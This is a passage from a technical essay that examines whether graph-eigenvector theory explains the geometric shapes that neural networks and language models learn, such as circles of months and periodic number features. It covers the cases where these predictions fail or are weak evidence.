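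In the same study, Gupta and colleagues dispute that the circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" moves the vector towards Sunday and "very late" moves it towards Tuesday. Gupta's team reproduced such shifts, but clock times moved the vector by at most 6.3°, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Neighbouring days, by comparison, were 44° to 60° apart. Moving a day's vector halfway towards the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. These results don't contradict the graph theory, which predicts only the positions of the seven days, not the arcs between them.

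There is still no proof that training a transformer on next-word prediction must lead to these eigenvectors. The closest general result is in *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (Zhang, 2025), which replaces the usual loss with a quadratic upper bound. If the output layer is linear and followed by a softmax, and its output vectors are bounded in size, then minimizing this bound becomes an eigenvector problem once every direction has been rescaled to equal variance. The solution aligns the model's internal directions with the words they predict.

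The problem is a form of canonical correlation analysis, which finds the most strongly correlated directions in two sets of variables. If each context and each next word had its own coordinate, this analysis would return the slow eigenvectors of the graph that joins contexts to the words that follow them. A real model, however, shares its parameters across contexts, and minimizing an upper bound on the loss does not necessarily minimize the loss. The rescaling also fixes the variance of every direction in advance, so even where the result applies, it describes which directions a model learns but cannot determine the spectral filter.

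## Where the predictions fail or prove too little

The theory's predictions are sometimes wrong. In other cases, the predicted shape appears, but so many other processes would produce it that the match is weak evidence for the theory.

### Waves in smooth data

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds waves in almost any data that vary smoothly. In "Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis" (2023), Shinn applied PCA to signals that were smooth in time or space, and to brief signals shifted in time. The components oscillated even though the signals did not. Dyer and Kording discuss this problem in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023).

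The effect of shifts is easy to derive. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* considers neurons that all respond with the same bell-shaped burst z(t) and differ only in strength. A single component describes them all. If neuron i responds early by a small time τᵢ, its response is approximately

aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t)

The second PCA component then has the shape of the slope z′. A bell's slope is positive on the way up and negative on the way down, so this component looks like one cycle of a wave. Larger shifts add a third component shaped like the second derivative, which changes sign twice. The three components have zero, one and two sign changes, like the first three eigenvectors of a chain.

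Smooth signals, like a ring of concepts, produce waves because the similarity between two points depends only on the distance between them. In *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, Park (2024) derives a version of this result for physical systems that behave the same way at every point of a lattice.

Even a random walk has the predicted shape. Suppose we make 100 vectors in a high-dimensional space, each equal to the previous one plus a random step. The squared distance between vectors i and j is then roughly proportional to |i − j|. After centring, the principal components are therefore approximately the chain's cosines, with the filter 1/λ, as they are for the logarithm of exponentially falling co-occurrence. The first component accounts for 61% of the variance and the second for 15%, and plotting one against the other gives the parabola predicted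 for historical years.

These vectors would also pass a test with shuffled labels, because shuffling destroys the smoothness. A stricter test would compare the data with equally smooth noise. Smith's *Monte Carlo SSA* describes such a test for apparent oscillations in climate records. For a chain of concepts, however, equally smooth noise would produce nearly the same eigenvectors, so the test could distinguish the data from noise only by the sizes of the components.

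The smoothness is still a finding, because nothing in a network's design puts the vector for 1914 next to the one for 1915. Their closeness must come from training. But once neighbouring years are close, the waves follow almost automatically, so they add little evidence for any particular theory of learning.

### Why horseshoes are so common

Diaconis and colleagues derive the horseshoe from a model of voting. Members of a legislature occupy points on a line of length 1, and each bill divides the line at a random point, with everyone to the left voting one way and everyone to the right the other. Two members then disagree with a probability equal to the distance between them. If similarity falls exponentially with this distance, the eigenvectors for a large legislature approach functions f that satisfy

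½ ∫ e^(−|x−y|) f(y) dy = λf(x)

where λ is an eigenvalue of the similarity matrix, not of a Laplacian. Differentiating the left side twice gives the left side minus f(x). So λf″ = λf − f, which we can rewrite as f″ = −a²f with a² = 1/λ − 1. The solutions are sines and cosines.

After centring, the first two eigenvectors are sin(3.67(x − ½)) and cos(6.39(x − ½)) minus a constant. The sine peaks at x = 0.93, so the last 7% of members at each end curl back towards the middle, unlike the ends of the Laplacian's parabola.

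Ecologists found a horseshoe in environmental data from Belgium, where the underlying order was mainly altitude. *Systematic analysis on the horse-shoe-like effect in PCA plots of scRNA-seq data* reports the same wave-shaped components in gene activity from human embryonic cells. These cases have little in common except that the items have an order and are less similar the farther apart they are in it.

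For votes in the House of Representatives, the model predicts the pattern of the eigenvalues better than their relative sizes. With two parties, it predicts one large eigenvalue and two equal smaller ones. The measured values were 0.132, 0.0076 and 0.0063, so the two smaller ones were close. But the first was 17 times the second, while the simplest form of the model gives a ratio of about 5.

Diaconis and colleagues also compared the order with ratings based on 20 votes chosen by a liberal advocacy group, and found that it did not reflect ideology alone. Two Republicans with the same rating of 15% were far apart in the plot. Each had taken the liberal side three times, but never on the same bill.

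### A graph for every picture

If a researcher can choose the graph after seeing the plot, a match is guaranteed. Let G be the matrix of inner products between any n centred vectors. Link every pair of items i and j with the weight

1 + εGᵢⱼ

where ε is positive and small enough to keep all the weights positive. The Laplacian of this graph is nI − J − εG, where J is a matrix of ones. It has the same eigenvectors as G, and an eigenvalue g of G becomes n − εg. The strongest principal component therefore matches the slowest-varying eigenvector, the next strongest matches the next slowest, and so on. This works for any vectors at all, including random ones.

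Researchers normally use much simpler graphs, which cannot fit every geometry. But they can still choose a ring if the weekday embeddings form a circle, a chain if they form an arc, and two communities if Saturday and Sunday lie apart from the rest. The match is informative only if the graph's weights come from a source other than the embeddings, such as the walk in a prompt or co-occurrence counts.

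### Predictions that could fail

Sizes and frequencies are riskier predictions than shapes. The table uses Karkada and colleagues' solution for a long chain whose similarities fall exponentially. The reach is the distance over which similarity falls to 37% of its starting value.

| Reach, as a share of the chain's length | Frequency of the second wave relative to the first | Variance of the first component relative to the second |
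|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.45 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 1.74 | 2.9 |
| Very long | 2 | 4 |

A researcher can measure the reach from text before looking at any embedding, so there is nothing to adjust in the other two columns. The predictions for years were close in both columns.

The order of the components is also a prediction that could fail. A network that learned a seven-pointed star of weekdays more strongly than the circle would contradict every theory in which the filter falls as frequency rises. Grid cells already break this order, because the models that produce hexagonal firing need a filter that peaks at intermediate wavelengths. The number of dimensions is another test, since it can distinguish a ring from a set of binary attributes.

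The riskiest test is to change the data. When Karkada and colleagues deleted the co-occurrences between months, the circle survived, which seems to contradict a theory based on links between months. Their reply is that the time of year is a hidden variable behind many words. Suppose that at time t, word i appears with probability P(i)(1 + g(t − tᵢ)), where tᵢ is the word's own season and g is largest at zero and averages to zero over the year. If words appear independently of one another at any given time, averaging over the year gives

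P(i,j) = P(i)P(j)[1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)]

where K(Δ) is the average of g(u)g(u + Δ). Co-occurrence then depends only on the time between two words' seasons, for "ski" and "beach" as much as for months. Chiang and colleagues had found similar robustness in 2020, when word analogies survived the removal of every sentence containing two of the words involved.

This reply explains the result but makes the theory harder to refute, because unnoticed seasonal words could account for any circle that survives. The small-vocabulary experiment partly addresses this concern, because seasonal words restored the circle and number words did not.

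### Long rectangles

For a rectangular sheet, the slow eigenvectors can be the wrong coordinates even with perfect data. Dsilva, Talmon and colleagues (2015), in *Parsimonious Representation of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems Through Manifold Learning*, start from the eigenvalues of a continuous strip with length L₁ and width L₂:

(k₁π/L₁)² + (k₂π/L₂)²

Here k₁ and k₂ count the half-waves along each side. The first wave across the width has eigenvalue (π/L₂)², and the second wave along the length has eigenvalue (2π/L₁)². The lengthwise eigenvalue is smaller whenever L₁ is more than twice L₂. The first two coordinates then both depend only on position along the length, and the sheet appears as a curve. In a country as long and thin as Chile, more than 20 north–south waves would come before the first east–west one.

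Goldberg, Zakai and colleagues (2008), in *Manifold Learning*, trace the failure to the requirement that every axis have the same variance. They compare two embeddings of a grid. One is the grid stretched until both axes have variance 1. The other collapses each column to a point and folds the resulting line into a V. If the column and row positions have variances σ² and τ², the energy of the stretched grid is proportional to 1/σ² + 1/τ², and that of the V is less than 5/σ² on the same scale. When the grid is more than twice as long as it is wide, σ² is greater than 4τ², so the V has lower energy.

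Laplacian eigenmaps can fail abruptly as a grid gets narrower. They recovered a grid of 81 × 41 points but turned one of 81 × 39 into a curve. Locally linear embedding and local tangent space alignment roughly recovered both grids, but slight noise made local tangent space alignment collapse a strip six times as long as it was wide.

A repeated direction is a function of an earlier one, as cos 2x is of cos x. Dsilva and colleagues use this to filter out repeats. They try to predict each eigenvector from the previous ones, using a separate linear fit around each point, and keep only those they cannot predict well. An earlier method recomputed the diffusion map many times, which was too slow for large data sets.

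This helps a researcher find the missing axis, but it does not change the network. A word embedding that keeps only its strongest components may lose the short axis altogether.

### Rare words, hubs and one-way links

Very uneven link weights can concentrate an eigenvector on a few nodes. Suppose the twelve months form a ring with links of weight 1, and a rare word such as "Candlemas" is attached to February with a link of weight 0.1. The slowest non-constant eigenvector of L then has 88% of its squared length on "Candlemas", and the circle of months moves to the second and third components.

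Dividing by degree solves this problem. In the eigenvectors of P, "Candlemas" lies in the same direction as February and about 15% further out. But P still has trouble with small, nearly separate groups. Suppose "Burkina" and "Faso" are joined by a link of weight 1, and the pair's links to the ring have a total weight of 0.01. The eigenvector that separates this pair has λ below 0.006, compared with 0.134 for the circle of months.

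The top eigenvectors of the adjacency matrix A tend to concentrate on hubs instead. A hub with m links to otherwise unconnected nodes has an eigenvector with eigenvalue √m and half its squared length on the hub. If m is greater than four, this eigenvector comes before every eigenvector of a separate ring. For this reason, common words such as "the" would dominate the top eigenvectors of raw co-occurrence counts. Karkada and colleagues avoid much of the problem by dividing out word frequency and applying PCA to one family of words at a time.

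One-way relations cause a different problem because their matrices are not symmetric. In rock–paper–scissors, if the graph links each item to the one it beats, P has a pair of complex eigenvalues, as it does for an animal that always runs the same way round a ring. The three items still form a triangle in the plane of that pair, but the triangle alone does not show which item beats which. A one-way chain, like the one-way track, has no eigenvector that orders its items.

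Averaging the two directions restores the usual eigenvectors but loses the direction of the links. Many learning processes do something similar, such as training word embeddings on co-occurrence counts that ignore word order. The theory can therefore cover the undirected part of a one-way relation, but a network that needs the direction has to represent it in some other way.

### Numbers

Numbers form a chain, so the theory predicts slow waves, but language models also have strong fast ones. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), Zhou and colleagues found periodic features in the vectors for whole numbers. In the model's later processing, the strongest features had periods of about 2, 2.5, 3.3, 5 and 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), describe numbers as a helix with one straight-line term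 and circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The straight-line term fits the theory, but the short periods do not. In a chain of 1,000 numbers, a wave of period 10 is the 200th non-constant eigenvector and a wave of period 5 is the 400th. A wave of period 2, which alternates between neighbours like the zigzags in some transformers, comes last.

A natural fix is to link two numbers from 00 to 99 if they have the same first digit or the same last digit. The smallest non-zero eigenvalue is then 10, and it has 18 independent eigenvectors, nine that depend only on the first digit and nine that depend only on the last. The last-digit eigenvectors are exactly the waves with periods 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and 2, so digit links explain the whole list at once.

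However, they give all five periods the same strength, while periods 2, 5 and 10 stand out in the number vectors. Linking consecutive last digits would make period 10 the strongest and period 2 the weakest. We could also link last digits that differ by 2, 3, 4 or 5, but that gives us five weights for five periods. Suitable weights can then produce any order, so the theory no longer predicts anything about the periods.

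This defense of the prediction therefore depends on whether the text itself contains these links. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this by training 300-million-parameter transformers on altered versions of the same 10 billion tokens. They measured how well a linear probe could read a number's last digit from its vector, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

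| Training text | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Original | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers in each sequence | 77.2 |
| At most one number in each sequence | 45.0 |
| Context of two tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers exchanged between sequences | 28.8 |
| Every number redrawn at random by its overall frequency | about 0 |

Peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 appeared in every version, including the last, which has no co-occurrence structure among numbers. They appeared even in a plain list of how often each number occurs, presumably because round numbers are common. The peaks alone are therefore not evidence of a graph.

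A peak at period 10 also does not show that the last digit can be read from a number's vector. It means that the average vectors for some last digits differ, but the vectors within each group may be so spread out that the groups overlap. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a larger peak than the transformer and still scored at chance.

The digits were readable only with co-occurrence, which partly supports this defense of the theory. But word2vec, which learns only from co-occurrence, scored 29.3 on the original text. The theory's pairwise statistics seem to explain only part of what a transformer learns about digits.

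These number features also matter for months. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as what month is six months after August. The model represents the months in a circle, but it answers by first calculating 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February. When the researchers copied the part of the internal vector that holds the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied it from a question about months into an addition prompt, the model output the sum or, oddly, the sum plus 100 in over 60% of cases, and it never output a month.

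The model does represent months in a circle, but it does not add them by rotating around it. The sum appears at layer 18, while a circle for the answer becomes readable only at layers 22 to 25. Just 28 neurons at layer 18 do the addition, in clusters that each handle one period. Feucht and colleagues also changed the answers for months, weekdays and hours using periodic features found in ordinary addition. They had to make those features ten times as strong, so other parts of the vector probably matter too.

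Defenders can reply that the theory concerns the shapes that text statistics produce, while calculation builds on those shapes later. Karkada and colleagues take this view of language models in general. The view is reasonable, but it means the theory cannot explain how a model uses a shape.

### What the task requires

The task can determine which waves a network learns. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on addition alone. In one version, numbers had up to nine digits and the model read them in blocks of three. Each block of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000, because anything above 999 carries into the next block. In the other version, every number fitted in a single block and no sum exceeded 999, so nothing wrapped around.

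With several blocks, networks trained with either of two optimizers grouped numbers almost perfectly by remainder modulo 2, 5 and 10. With a single block, the learned waves varied with the optimizer and the random starting weights, and the probes stayed near chance. The single-block task also had less variety, with only about 500,000 distinct sums, repeated roughly 1,000 times.

A chain graph cannot predict how learned number representations differ between number bases, because the order of the numbers is the same in every base. Networks trained in base 10 learned remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10, and those trained in base 15 learned remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the waves had arbitrary periods and the probes performed at chance.

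### How many dimensions are available

The number of dimensions can also change the shape without any change in the graph. As the autoencoders of Prieto and colleagues grew, their ring of 12 features went from a circle to six perpendicular pairs of opposite features, and then to 12 perpendicular directions. All three arrangements can have the ring's sines and cosines as eigenvectors, but with different filters. The circle keeps only the waves that go round once. The opposite pairs keep the waves that go round one, three or five times, at equal strength, and remove the others. The perpendicular directions keep every wave equally. A filter that always falls with λ therefore describes only the smallest network.

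Real models must also fit many unrelated features into the same space. Karkada and colleagues address part of this problem with a model in which the season and binary attributes such as gender both affect co-occurrence, and the circle of months still emerges. Their model describes embeddings learned from pairwise statistics and has no counterpart to the autoencoder's nonlinearity, which makes the opposite pairs possible.
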